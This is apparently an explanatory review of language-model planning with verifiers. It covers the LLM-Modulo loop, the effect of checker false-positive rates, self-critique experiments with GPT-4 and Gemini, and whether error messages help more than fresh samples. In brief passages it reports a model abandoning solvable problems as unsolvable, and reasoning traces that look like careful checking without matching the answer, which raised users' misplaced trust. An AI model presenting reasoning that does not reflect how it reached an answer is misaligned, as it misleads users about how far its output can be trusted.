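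The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula. A rejected plan leads to another attempt with the same odds, so patience can't improve the quality of what the loop accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same expression and calls it a precision ceiling. With N attempts, the probability of ending up with a valid plan is

(valid share) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f.

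Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. In the Blocksworld example, the probability of success is 34% after one attempt, 63% after three and 71% after five, and never exceeds 75%.

If f is 0, the formula becomes p(1 − n) divided by itself, so every accepted plan is valid whatever p and n are, as long as the checker accepts something. False negatives then only make the loop take longer. With n = 0.155, the loop needs about 3.0 attempts on average, compared with 2.5 for a checker that makes no mistakes. The flawed GPT-4 checker would need only 2.2, because it accepts some invalid plans and stops early. A low number of rounds can therefore be a bad sign. In the 100-problem experiment, the self-critique loop took 3.48 rounds on average and the VAL loop took 4.18.

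Plans accepted by the same checker are much more likely to be valid when the planner is better. At p = 0.9, about 98% of accepted plans would be valid, compared with about 34% at p = 0.1. An unreliable checker therefore does worst on problems the planner usually gets wrong, which is where people most need a checker.

### Why real loops depart from the formula

In the self-critique loop, 54 of the 92 accepted plans were valid, or 59% rather than 75%. One likely reason is that problems differ in difficulty. In an extreme case with the same average success rate, GPT-4 would always solve 40 problems out of 100 and never solve the other 60. The easy problems would yield 40 valid plans. On each hard problem, the checker would have 15 chances to accept an invalid plan, and at f = 0.186 it would do so about 95% of the time. The loop would then accept about 97 plans, of which 41% would be valid. The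 observed 59% lies between this 41% and the 75% expected if every problem were equally hard.

Iyengar reports that a small Llama model solved problems from a mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would have produced at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The chance calculated from the measured solve rates was 61%, because difficulty was uneven and the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

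The attempts aren't independent either. Each new prompt contains the earlier plans and the checker's criticism, which may be wrong. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 invented facts about which preconditions held, and such errors could push the next plan away from a correct answer. Different checkers also tend to make the same mistakes. In another of Iyengar's tests, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A second opinion from a similar model may therefore add little.

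Uneven difficulty also affects the VAL loop, but more tolerably. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.95% of problems, whereas the real loop solved 88%. It left the rest unsolved, but VAL accepted no invalid plans.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming, where the usual checker is a set of tests that may miss bugs. They generated programs until one passed the ordinary tests, then ran it on a much larger hidden set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. For many of these models, unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed the ordinary tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even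 if computing were free, and could be zero for a weak model and a high penalty.

The verifier's false-positive rate does not have to be exactly zero. Iyengar shows that, compared with a checker that has the same false-negative rate but no false positives, the loss in success rate over N attempts is at most N times the average false-positive rate. A checker that wrongly accepts one invalid plan in a thousand would therefore lower the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points over 15 attempts. That loss is acceptable for many household tasks, though perhaps not for a spacecraft. In practice, the aim is a very low false-positive rate, and a formal validator is the most dependable way to get one, provided that somebody can write the formal rules.

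### Correct according to which rules?

That condition is the basis of the main reply to the Arizona State group. VAL checks a plan against a domain file and a goal, either of which can be wrong. In the kitchen robot experiments described earlier, a purple block was too heavy for the robot to lift. Blocksworld doesn't represent weight, so VAL would accept a plan to pick up that block. If a user wanted A on B and also wanted C off the table, but wrote only the first part into the goal, VAL would accept a plan that leaves C on the table.

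The framework's designers describe a plan that passes VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model", where the model is the formal description of the domain. They also allow a language model to help write that description, with people approving the result, so the guarantee depends on those people noticing if a precondition is missing.

The same difficulty arises with mathematical proofs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) examines a method in which the proof checker Lean verifies each step of a language model's reasoning. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but the language model writes the statements and decides which cases to cover, so a valid proof may still omit a case.

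Many tasks have no formal rules or goal. Stroebl and colleagues list perfect verification as unavailable in most domains, and their survey classes even the LLM-Modulo travel planner as a system with an imperfect verifier. Samani and Atkeson agree that a validator stops invalid plans however unreliable the model is, but point out that many requirements have no such check, or have one that takes too many resources to run. A simulator may not solve this problem either, because its prediction of a physical outcome guarantees nothing until someone has measured its errors against reality.

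The guarantee is strongest where the rules and the goal are fully formal, but a conventional planner could often solve those problems without a language model. Where the rules are only partly formal, LLM-Modulo can still use partial critics, but its guarantee then covers only the requirements they check. LLM-Modulo is most useful between these two cases, on tasks such as those in VirtualHome.

### The view in 2026

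Language models have become much better at planning since these experiments, and the Arizona State group has an explanation consistent with its position. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe how developers train reasoning models. The model attempts many problems, an outside program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They regard this as moving the LLM-Modulo loop into training, so that the model absorbs some of the verifier's knowledge.

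After training, however, the verifier is gone. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the long reasoning a model writes before its answer cannot replace it, however careful that reasoning looks. They trained models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search algorithm. Some models learned from steps that belonged to a different maze, yet their answers were at least as accurate as those of models trained on the correct steps. In a separate study with people, showing the reasoning made users more likely to trust an answer whether or not it was correct. The researchers advise basing trust on a check of the solution itself, by the user or by a verifier built for that kind of problem.

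The maze models were trained for a single narrow task, so it is uncertain how far that result applies to the largest commercial systems. It does show that a model can produce either correct-looking reasoning or a correct answer without the other, so a page of apparent checking doesn't prove that a plan works.

In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati still described reasoning models as doing approximate retrieval, somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. He credited part of their success to the ordinary software around them that verifies their output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, saying the company's model had solved a famous mathematical problem by reasoning as a human would, and that humans don't use the proof checker Lean when they reason. He also dismissed some well-known negative results about reasoning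 models as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete systems.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has now outscored the best conventional planner, which makes it hard to defend the strongest claim from 2024, that language models can't plan by themselves. The claim about verification doesn't depend on that one, since Corrêa and colleagues still used a validator to find out which of Gemini's plans worked.

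## The case for models checking their own plans

The Arizona State group's evidence about verification comes mostly from GPT-4. In December 2025, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a language model could check its own Blocksworld plans almost as usefully as VAL if the prompt made it check them one action at a time. With this procedure, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from solving half of the problems to nearly nine in ten, without feedback from an outside program on whether a plan worked.

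Bohnet and colleagues accept that the earlier self-critique loops failed, and they blame poor checking, since the models approved far too many invalid plans. Their experiments suggest that much of the problem was how researchers had asked the models to check. They also think self-critique works better for planning than for general reasoning, because a planning problem, unlike a school mathematics problem, usually comes with a list of what each step requires. A model can therefore check a plan by following rules.

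They also argue that it is unrealistic to assume an oracle exists for most planning tasks of interest, such as arranging a holiday or scheduling meetings.

### The loop and the critique prompt

The method uses one model in two roles:

1. The model receives the domain file, some solved example problems (usually 16) and the new problem. It writes a plan and nothing else.
2. In a separate prompt, the same model receives the rules, the problem and the plan. It writes a critique that ends with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached.
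3. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops and returns the plan.
4. Otherwise, the program adds the plan and the critique to the planning prompt, asks the model to explain the error and fix it, and goes back to the first step. It allows up to 10 retries.

If the retries run out, the loop returns the last plan even though the model has rejected it. Bohnet and colleagues use VAL only to score the plan that the loop returns.

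The critique prompt instructs the model to copy out each action's preconditions from the domain file, state whether each one holds, then apply the action and write down the resulting state. It also tells the model not to skip steps. These instructions describe VAL's procedure in prose, but a language model carries out every step and can make a mistake at any of them.

Take the problem from the start of the report, where C is on A and the goal is A on B. If the model checked accurately, the loop might run like this:

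| Round | Plan | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up A, stack A on B | Picking up A requires A to be clear, and C is on A | Wrong |
| 2 | Unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B | Step 1 works and leaves the hand holding C; step 2 requires an empty hand | Wrong |
| 3 | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | Every precondition holds, and A is on B at the end | Correct |

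Round 2 shows why the model has to write out the state. Someone who remembered only that C was no longer on A would probably approve step 2. The written state also shows that the hand is holding C, which makes the conflict hard to overlook.

Bohnet and colleagues show a real run with five blocks. Block 5 is on block 2, which is on block 1, which is on block 4, and block 3 is on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. The first plan fails at step 9, which is to pick up block 2 from underneath block 3. The critique correctly identifies the problem, that block 2 is not clear, but also includes the false claim that block 2 is not on the table, where step 4 put it. The second plan also fails at step 9. The third reaches the goal after six steps but then has an extra step, to pick up block 1 from the table when it is on block 4. The critique identifies the errors in both of these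 plans.

The last critique goes through a valid eight-step plan and accepts it, but makes mistakes in tracking the blocks. The state it writes after step 6 describes block 3 as both clear and not clear, and omits that block 2 is on block 5. Its conclusion still correctly lists block 2 as being on block 5, so the written states can't be the whole basis for the verdict. The printed run also shows the first failed plan again just above this critique, instead of the valid plan. This is probably a copying error by the researchers, though the run would look the same if the model had checked a different plan from the one in its prompt.

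### Results with Gemini 1.5 Pro

All the models in these experiments date from October 2024. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% with its first plan and 85.5% with self-critique. When Bohnet and colleagues had the model write five critiques of each plan and take a majority vote, it solved 89.3%. With feedback from VAL in place of its own critiques, it solved 91.5%.

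The table below gives the results without voting. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the improvement from using a validator the model achieved by itself.

| Test | First plan | Self-critique | Validator feedback | Share of validator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
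| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

In Mini-Grid, a robot has to find its way through rooms and use keys. Mini-Grid's problem descriptions are long, so some runs reached the prompt length limit and stopped early, which may have lowered the scores.

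Mystery Blocksworld matters most for the dispute about retrieval. If a model judged plans only by guessing from familiar words, misleading names should make its verdicts unreliable. That fits the GPT-4 result, where Stechly and colleagues got no correct plans from self-critique on this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, gained 13 points from self-critique, and with voting it reached 37.8%, matching its score with the validator. Its low final score therefore reflects its ability to write and repair plans under strange names more than its ability to check them. But even perfect feedback adds little here, so this isn't a demanding test of the checker.

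Within each family of problems, the model's checking fell further behind VAL's as the problems got harder. One likely reason is that longer plans give the model more chances to make a mistake, while VAL's accuracy doesn't depend on plan length. If the model handled each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get through a 10-step plan without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a 50-step plan only about 61% of the time.

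On Blocksworld with three to seven blocks, most of the model's checking errors were false positives, in which it accepted an invalid plan and ended the loop. It seldom rejected a valid plan. On 1,000 problems, using five votes raised the success rate from 79.7% to 84.6% but increased the number of model calls from about 6,300 to 14,000. Two votes did just as well (84.5%), probably because a tie counted as a rejection.

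Two other large models improved by similar amounts on the problems with three to five blocks. With a critique prompt that contained no examples, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a much smaller open model with 27 billion parameters, improved a little on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that more capable models are better at improving themselves. These results fit that conclusion, but one small model is weak evidence for it.

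They also tested nine less common domains from the AutoPlanBench test collection, with 21 problems in each and one solved example in the prompt. Self-critique raised the average in all nine. It rose from 4.7% to 91.4% in Satellite and from 3.8% to 100% in Movie, but only from zero to 7.6% in Rovers.

### What the first plan lacked

Those gains are so large that we should ask what was wrong with the first plans. The planning prompt forbids any text besides the plan, so the model can't write out its reasoning until the critique. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model reason at all, rather than from having it check an existing plan.

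Other results make this plausible. AutoPlanBench had already reported 100% on Movie from a model that reasoned before answering, with no critique. It also reported 95% on Ferry, where the self-critique loop reached only 61.9%, but 50% on Satellite, where self-critique did much better. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026), GPT-4o's success rate on 40 solvable problems rose from 57.5% to 77.5% when it was asked to think step by step before writing a plan. GPT-4o gained about as much from self-critique, although the problems were different and a difference of this size on 40 problems could still be chance.

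Nobody has yet tested a loop in which the model reasons before its first plan and then criticises that plan. Bohnet and colleagues mention combining reasoning and critique as future work. Until someone does, the gap between the first two columns of their table is an upper limit on what critique adds to a model already allowed to reason.

### Which instructions made the difference

The best evidence for step-by-step checking is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. Bohnet and colleagues used 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks and removed instructions from the critique prompt one after another. Each row below also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

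| Critique prompt | First plan | After up to 10 retries | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no examples | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the domain file | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the numbered procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without the order to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The final prompt still asks the model to verify the plan, reason while doing so, and end with a verdict, but it produced almost no improvement. Telling the model to check carefully is evidently not enough; it also needs to know what checking involves. Removing the numbered procedure produced the largest drop, about 10 points, but Bohnet and colleagues didn't remove it while leaving the domain file in place, so its separate effect is unknown.

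With the weak prompt, most failures happened because the model accepted an invalid plan, which can be inferred from the number of calls. Each round takes two calls, one for the plan and one for the critique, so a problem that used all 11 attempts would take 22. Since the average was 3.4, at most about 7% of problems can have run that long. But 42.5% ended with an invalid plan, so the model must have accepted the plan in at least five out of six of those cases. Valmeekam and colleagues saw the same failure in GPT-4 in 2023.

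It is tempting to conclude that the earlier researchers simply used a bad prompt. Bohnet and colleagues partly tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the critique templates from Stechly and colleagues, along with one solved example for planning. A plain template and one that asked for reasoning gave these results:

| Problem description | Template | First plan | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | Plain | 18.5% | 19.2% |
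| Ordinary English | With reasoning | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Plain | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | With reasoning | 39.2% | 65.0% |

A newer model with the plain template did little better than before, so better models don't explain all of the improvement. But a reasoning template from the older work produced a gain of nearly 26 points once the problem was in PDDL. The prompt, the notation and the model all seem to matter, and no experiment varies the three separately with both GPT-4 and a newer model. It is fair to summarize the ablation as showing that earlier self-critique failed because nobody made the model check each step, but this is too simple as an account of the history.

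### How independent is the check?

Bohnet and colleagues call their method intrinsic, meaning that it uses no external verifier and no further training. This is true of the loop itself, but outside knowledge enters in other ways, some more important than others.

The domain file is the most important of these. It puts the formal rules in the critique prompt, so the model doesn't have to discover that a block must be clear before the hand can lift it. *LLM-Modulo* also relies on a person writing down those rules. Anyone who has the rules and the formal problem, which is also in the prompt, can run VAL and get an exact answer at once. Every benchmark in the paper can be checked this way. The experiments show that a model can do a validator's job fairly well where a validator is available, and the claim about holidays and meetings extrapolates from that result.

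Removing the domain file from the critique prompt lowered the score by only five points, but this is weak evidence that the model doesn't need it. The planning prompt still contained the rules, and Gemini had very likely learned them in training, since Blocksworld is the most widely used example in the field. Mystery Blocksworld would have been a better test, because a model can't work out from general knowledge that it must have "province" before it can "attack". Bohnet and colleagues report no such experiment.

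A model given the rules won't necessarily follow them, either. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) reports frequent violations of rules stated in the prompt. So the step-by-step critique adds to what the domain file provides by getting the model to use that information.

The second route is the set of worked critiques. For their best Blocksworld result, the researchers put eight example critiques in the prompt. They wrote one by hand, had the model produce more on training problems, and kept only examples whose verdicts agreed with a PDDL validator. Any leak through these examples mattered very little, since the model solved 79.7% of the problems with three to seven blocks when given them and 79.5% without them. The researchers also used the version without examples for the Logistics and Mini-Grid domains and for GPT-4o and Claude.

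Bohnet and colleagues also used a validator, VAL, when designing their method. They chose the number of solved planning examples and compared several prompts using VAL's scores on validation problems. A team whose task has no validator would have to make these choices some other way, perhaps by having people judge a sample of plans.

The paper's problems in ordinary English come closest to the tasks that motivate it. Self-critique still helped on these, at least with the reasoning template, but left seven in ten unsolved. They also had complete and unambiguous rules, unlike a request to plan a pleasant week in Portugal.

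Self-critique also lacks the validator's guarantee. Even with voting, 10.7% of the returned plans for three to five blocks (about 64 of 600) were invalid, and the user would have no way to identify the invalid plans that the model had approved. The two loops have very close average success rates, but the missing guarantee still matters a great deal for tasks in which a bad plan does real damage.

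### Replies and newer models

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, reports that papers on self-correction without outside feedback have become rare. Almost every new system it covers gets its criticism from an external source, such as running code or a formal solver. This shows what developers now choose to build, but it is weaker evidence about whether Bohnet and colleagues are right, since a developer who has a solver has good reason to use it either way.

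Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues come closest to a reply. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.0 models on problems from five domains, and checked every plan against hidden PDDL rules. In one method, the model criticised and revised its plan for up to three rounds. This never beat a single attempt by more than five points, and it made no difference for GPT-4o. However, the model could critique only misspelled names, wrong numbers of arguments and formatting. The researchers left out preconditions because Stechly and colleagues had found models unreliable at judging them, so this test could hardly have overturned that earlier finding.

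Their second kind of critic did judge actions. An agent carried out its plan one action at a time, and the first impossible action ended the run. Before each action, a second call to the same model reviewed the proposed action and could send it back. This helped none of the four models. GPT-4o solved 40% of the problems without the critic and 35% with it, and impossible actions ended about two-thirds of the runs either way. The critic also used up the agent's limited number of calls, so 15% of runs timed out, compared with 0.6% without it.

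This does count against the idea that adding a critic is enough. It is a different task from the one Gemini 1.5 Pro faced, though. The critic had to judge from the agent's history and couldn't look up the current state, which the agents themselves rarely did. It also had no finished plan to go through from the beginning, and an error that got past it was final. GPT-4o appears in both studies, gaining 21 points in one and losing five in the other, so the way a model does its checking probably matters a good deal. (The loss of five points is two problems out of 40.)

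*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) still cites the older negative findings as the state of knowledge about self-critique. In its experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked inside a simulator that carried out each action and returned the resulting state, so the model never had to write the state itself. It solved 68 of 102 Blocksworld problems. When the same model wrote complete plans and tried again until a validator accepted one or time ran out, it solved 65. In the simulator, the model gave up on six problems because it judged them unsolvable. The other method found valid plans for four of those six, so an accurate record of the state evidently doesn't make a model a good judge of its own progress.

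*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for self-checking on tasks without formal rules. It tested 12 models on planning with software tools and found that a round of refinement helped a lot when the model had to write a whole plan. Refinement helped less when the model only had to choose the next step or two, and there it could lead to over-correction, in which the model spoils a good answer. A language model did the scoring, so any errors it made affect these results. On 400 further tasks that agents could carry out, plans revised with guidance from the benchmark also led to better execution, but that guidance is a form of outside help.

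Problem size is a further concern because Bohnet and colleagues tested no more than seven blocks. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper but does not repeat the experiment. It reports that Gemini 3 Flash and two other models solved at most 20% of 30-block problems when planning directly from English descriptions. When Gemini 3 Flash instead translated the description into a PDDL task file, with the domain file supplied, it made no mistakes on problems of up to 100 blocks. If a model can write the task file that reliably, a user may be able to have a validator, at least where someone has already written the domain file.

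The strongest models now plan much better than those of October 2024. Corrêa and colleagues used no critique loop, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of their 45 Blocksworld tasks, which had up to 477 blocks. When they replaced every name with a random string, it solved 231 of the 360 tasks across all eight domains, only 14 fewer than before. By contrast, Bohnet and colleagues needed self-critique and voting to solve 37.8% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks with only a few blocks.

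Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at length before it answers, and it used many more tokens on the renamed tasks. That reasoning may well include some of the checks in the critique prompt, in which case a separate critique would help it less than it helped Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the critique could also help it more, since a better model should make fewer mistakes when it traces a plan. This would be easy to test because the prompt is short and needs no examples.

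## Whether the error message helps or only the extra attempt

A planning loop gives the model more attempts, and a checker, either VAL or the model itself, picks out one that works. From the second round on, the prompt also contains the failed plans and a message about what was wrong with them. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-4 solved 87% of Blocksworld problems with VAL's messages but only 40% in one attempt.

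Researchers can separate the effect of the error message from the effect of extra attempts by running the loop in three ways with the same sound verifier. With fresh samples, the model gets the original prompt every time, with no sign that earlier plans failed, so this version measures the value of extra attempts alone. With a bare verdict, the prompt also includes the failed plans and the fact that they are invalid. With an error message, it also includes the reason they are invalid.

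### GPT-4 with different amounts of feedback

Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds on 50 Blocksworld problems with each kind of message:

| Message from VAL | Solved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 37 of 50 | 5.38 |
| First error | 43 of 50 | 4.18 |
| All errors | 43 of 50 | 4.42 |

The researchers concluded that the amount of feedback made very little difference, but their sample is too small to support that. If the groups of 50 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between giving only a verdict and giving the first error would run from about −4 to +28 percentage points, which is compatible with either no benefit or a large one. The experiment also had no fresh samples. The researchers ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, a setting meant to make it give the same answer to the same prompt, so asking again without feedback would not have helped.

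Stechly and colleagues added fresh samples and used 100 problems in each of four domains, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. In Game of 24, the error message was the value of the wrong expression, so they could not test a longer one.

| Domain | One attempt | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
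| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

They conclude that the content of criticism matters less than earlier papers claimed, and that much of the improvement comes from making enough guesses and checking them with a sound verifier. The verifier is essential. When they took the most common of 15 answers instead of using a verifier to choose, GPT-4 scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, hardly different from its scores with a single attempt.

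The claim about content fits three of the four domains, where naming the first error changed the score by at most two problems out of 100 compared with a bare verdict. In Blocksworld, naming the first error added 27 problems. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, and more attempts can't explain it, since even 25 fresh samples left GPT-4 at 72%. Extra guesses do supply most of the improvement over a single attempt, with 15 fresh samples accounting for 28 of the 47 points gained. The other 19 points cut the failure rate from about a third of the problems to about an eighth.

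The small differences elsewhere don't prove that messages are useless there. When scores are around 40%, two results from 100 problems each must differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Chance could also explain why the bare verdict did eight points worse than fresh samples in Blocksworld.

The domains probably differ because some messages are much easier to act on than others. Telling GPT-4 that its expression makes 12 and not 24 does little to narrow down which expression to try next. In graph colouring, recolouring one point to fix a clash may create another. In Blocksworld, the message "A is not clear" comes close to naming the missing step, at least for a model that can apply the usual rules for stacking blocks. Mystery Blocksworld replaces "clear" with "province" in the same message, and there the message didn't help.

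Listing every error never did better than listing only the first, perhaps because the later errors follow an impossible action and so concern states the plan could never reach.

The two papers' Blocksworld results are probably not independent. Both report 40% for one attempt and 55% for self-critique, and Stechly and colleagues describe their study as building on two workshop papers from 2023.

Feedback also makes the prompts longer. Suppose the original prompt has b tokens and each failed plan, with its message, adds a tokens. Then n rounds of feedback send the model a total of

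nb + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens, while n fresh samples send only nb. If b is 1,000 and a is 200, 15 rounds send 36,000 tokens, enough for the prompts of 36 fresh samples. Stechly and colleagues included the column with 25 samples for this reason, and those samples beat every kind of feedback outside Blocksworld. A loop that succeeds early avoids most of the cost, though, and with first-error messages GPT-4 needed only about four rounds on average.

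### Why extra samples help less than the formula predicts

If every sample has the same probability p of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k samples is valid is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table below compares this formula with what GPT-4 achieved, using its score on a single attempt as p.

| Domain | p | 15 samples: predicted | Measured | 25 samples: predicted | Measured |
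|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | over 99% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

The predictions are far too high because, as in the self-critique loop, problems differ in difficulty and p is only an average. Suppose a test has two problems, one that the model solves 80% of the time and one that it never solves. The average is 40%, so the formula predicts 64% after two samples. But the model will solve the first problem 96% of the time and the second never, for an average of 48%. The second sample adds little because the model usually solves the first problem without it and can't solve the other at all.

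The same thing happens whenever difficulty varies. If problem i has probability pᵢ, the expected share solved is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. Because the function (1 − p)^k is convex (its graph bends upwards), Jensen's inequality implies that the true failure rate is at least (1 − p)^k, where p is the average probability. Bay and Yearick (2026) use this argument in *When More Sampling Hurts* to prove that the formula is an upper bound on the share solved. For two or more samples, it is exact only if every problem has the same probability. Spreading the probabilities further apart around the same average can only widen the gap between the formula and the true share.

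When problems vary in difficulty, repeated sampling can leave far more of them unsolved than their average success rate suggests. Suppose the problems' probabilities of being solved by a single sample are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 50%. The share still unsolved after k samples is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine samples and 5% after 19. If every problem had a probability of 50%, only 0.2% would be unsolved after nine.

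Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern when they analysed attempts by Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of having no correct answer fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Averaged over the problems, it fell much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b, because a few problems had a tiny chance of success per attempt. They prove that, under mild conditions, this power law arises exactly when the density of problems with success probability p is roughly proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. In the evenly spread example, b = 1.

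Researchers therefore have to run the fresh samples rather than calculate what they would have achieved. On Blocksworld, the calculation would predict that 15 samples solve nearly 100% of the problems. That would make VAL's error messages look harmful, because GPT-4 solved 87% in 15 rounds with them. In the actual runs, going from 15 to 25 fresh samples solved only four more problems, so most of the remaining ones probably had a very low chance of being solved by any one sample. The error messages presumably raised that chance on some of the hard problems.

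### Three levels of detail in CAPE

Raman and colleagues examined the same question in CAPE, which re-prompts the model after each impossible step. The least detailed message was "Task failed". The next named the action and the object, as in "I cannot grab the plate", and the most detailed gave the cause. None of the messages included worked examples of corrections.

| Message | VirtualHome: executable | Correct | Re-prompts per plan | Spot: executable | Correct | Re-prompts per plan |
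|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Task failed" | 97.57% | 41.11% | 1.08 | 75% | 18.33% | 2.25 |
| Failed action named | 97.86% | 42.22% | 0.93 | 75% | 20.00% | 1.83 |
| Cause explained | 98.29% | 42.59% | 0.72 | 100% | 31.67% | 1.91 |

In VirtualHome, these percentages correspond to 683, 685 and 688 executable plans out of 700. The shortest message already got nearly every plan to run, so executability left little room for a better message to show its value. The detail did make repairs more efficient. With "Task failed", the model got past 26% of the errors it met, compared with 33% when the message named the action and 42% when it gave the cause. Explaining the cause seems to have helped most with the hardest errors, such as having too many objects on the table. The model resolved about 24 of those and failed on about six, compared with about four and 11 for "Task failed". (These counts come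 from rounded percentages, and each version met a different set of errors.)

The difference looks larger in the robot results, but they cover only six tasks in two scenes. The rise from 75% to 100% represents three more executable plans, 12 instead of nine. If the message made no difference, all three failures would still occur in the same group about one time in five. Correctness scores were also higher when the message gave the cause, with 19 favourable votes out of 60, against 11 for "Task failed".

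Even re-prompting with only "Task failed" did far better in VirtualHome than re-sampling, which got only about three-quarters of plans to run. The message may not explain the difference, since re-prompting also has the model write new suggestions, while re-sampling only chooses among those it has already made. CAPE's tests can't separate the two effects because they have no condition in which the model writes a new step without being told that the last one failed.

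### Reasoning models

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the detail of feedback for reasoning models, and none seems to repeat the GPT-4 comparison on Blocksworld. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 went from 94% to 100% on Blocksworld with detailed error messages. But its ablation compares the full loop only with plain prompting, so the gain may come from the extra attempts. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, VAL's messages roughly halved the number of further checks that the largest DeepSeek model needed to reach an executable plan.

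Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*. A model plans a job for several machines, such as trucks, drones and robot arms, and a solver looks for movements that would carry out the plan. If the solver fails, it reports which constraint was broken and which tasks were under way. In one example, two trucks would have collided where their routes crossed. The solver reported the minimum distance and both movements, and the model sent one truck on a 37-metre detour. At one metre per second, the truck would have missed a 20-second deadline. In response to a second report, the model planned two 20-metre routes that use the same stretch of road at different times.

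Dai and colleagues compared these reports with a bare notice that an error had occurred, and with stopping at the solver's first failure. Each figure below is the success rate over 140 runs, five on each of 28 tasks.

| Model | No replanning | Bare notice | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 63.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 50.0% | 58.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.1% | 65.0% | 76.4% |

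For GPT-5 and Qwen, most of the gain from replanning depended on the details in the error reports, while DeepSeek achieved about two-thirds of its gain with only the bare notice. The effect of the details also varied greatly between scenes. In the scene with the trucks and a robot arm, Qwen succeeded in 95% of runs with detailed reports and in none with the bare notice. Without that scene, Qwen's overall gap between the two conditions would shrink from 23 points to 11. Dai and colleagues didn't test starting again from the original prompt, which might have worked better than the bare notice.

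*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) did include independent restarts, though for a different kind of task. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning at the provider's default setting, wrote rules for steering an agent across a grid where moves sometimes slip sideways. A program called PRISM calculated the worst-case probability that the rules would meet each requirement. The feedback included these probabilities, the positions where runs most often went wrong, and the rules responsible.

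Under the same cap on attempts, rules written with feedback passed on 91.3% of new random grids, while rules from restarts passed on 77.0%. A single attempt reached 76.2%, so restarting added less than one percentage point. On maps with a regular layout, restarts helped much more, raising the pass rate from 43.1% for one attempt to 75.0%, while feedback reached 89.4%. On a benchmark based on a Mars rover, both methods scored 100%.

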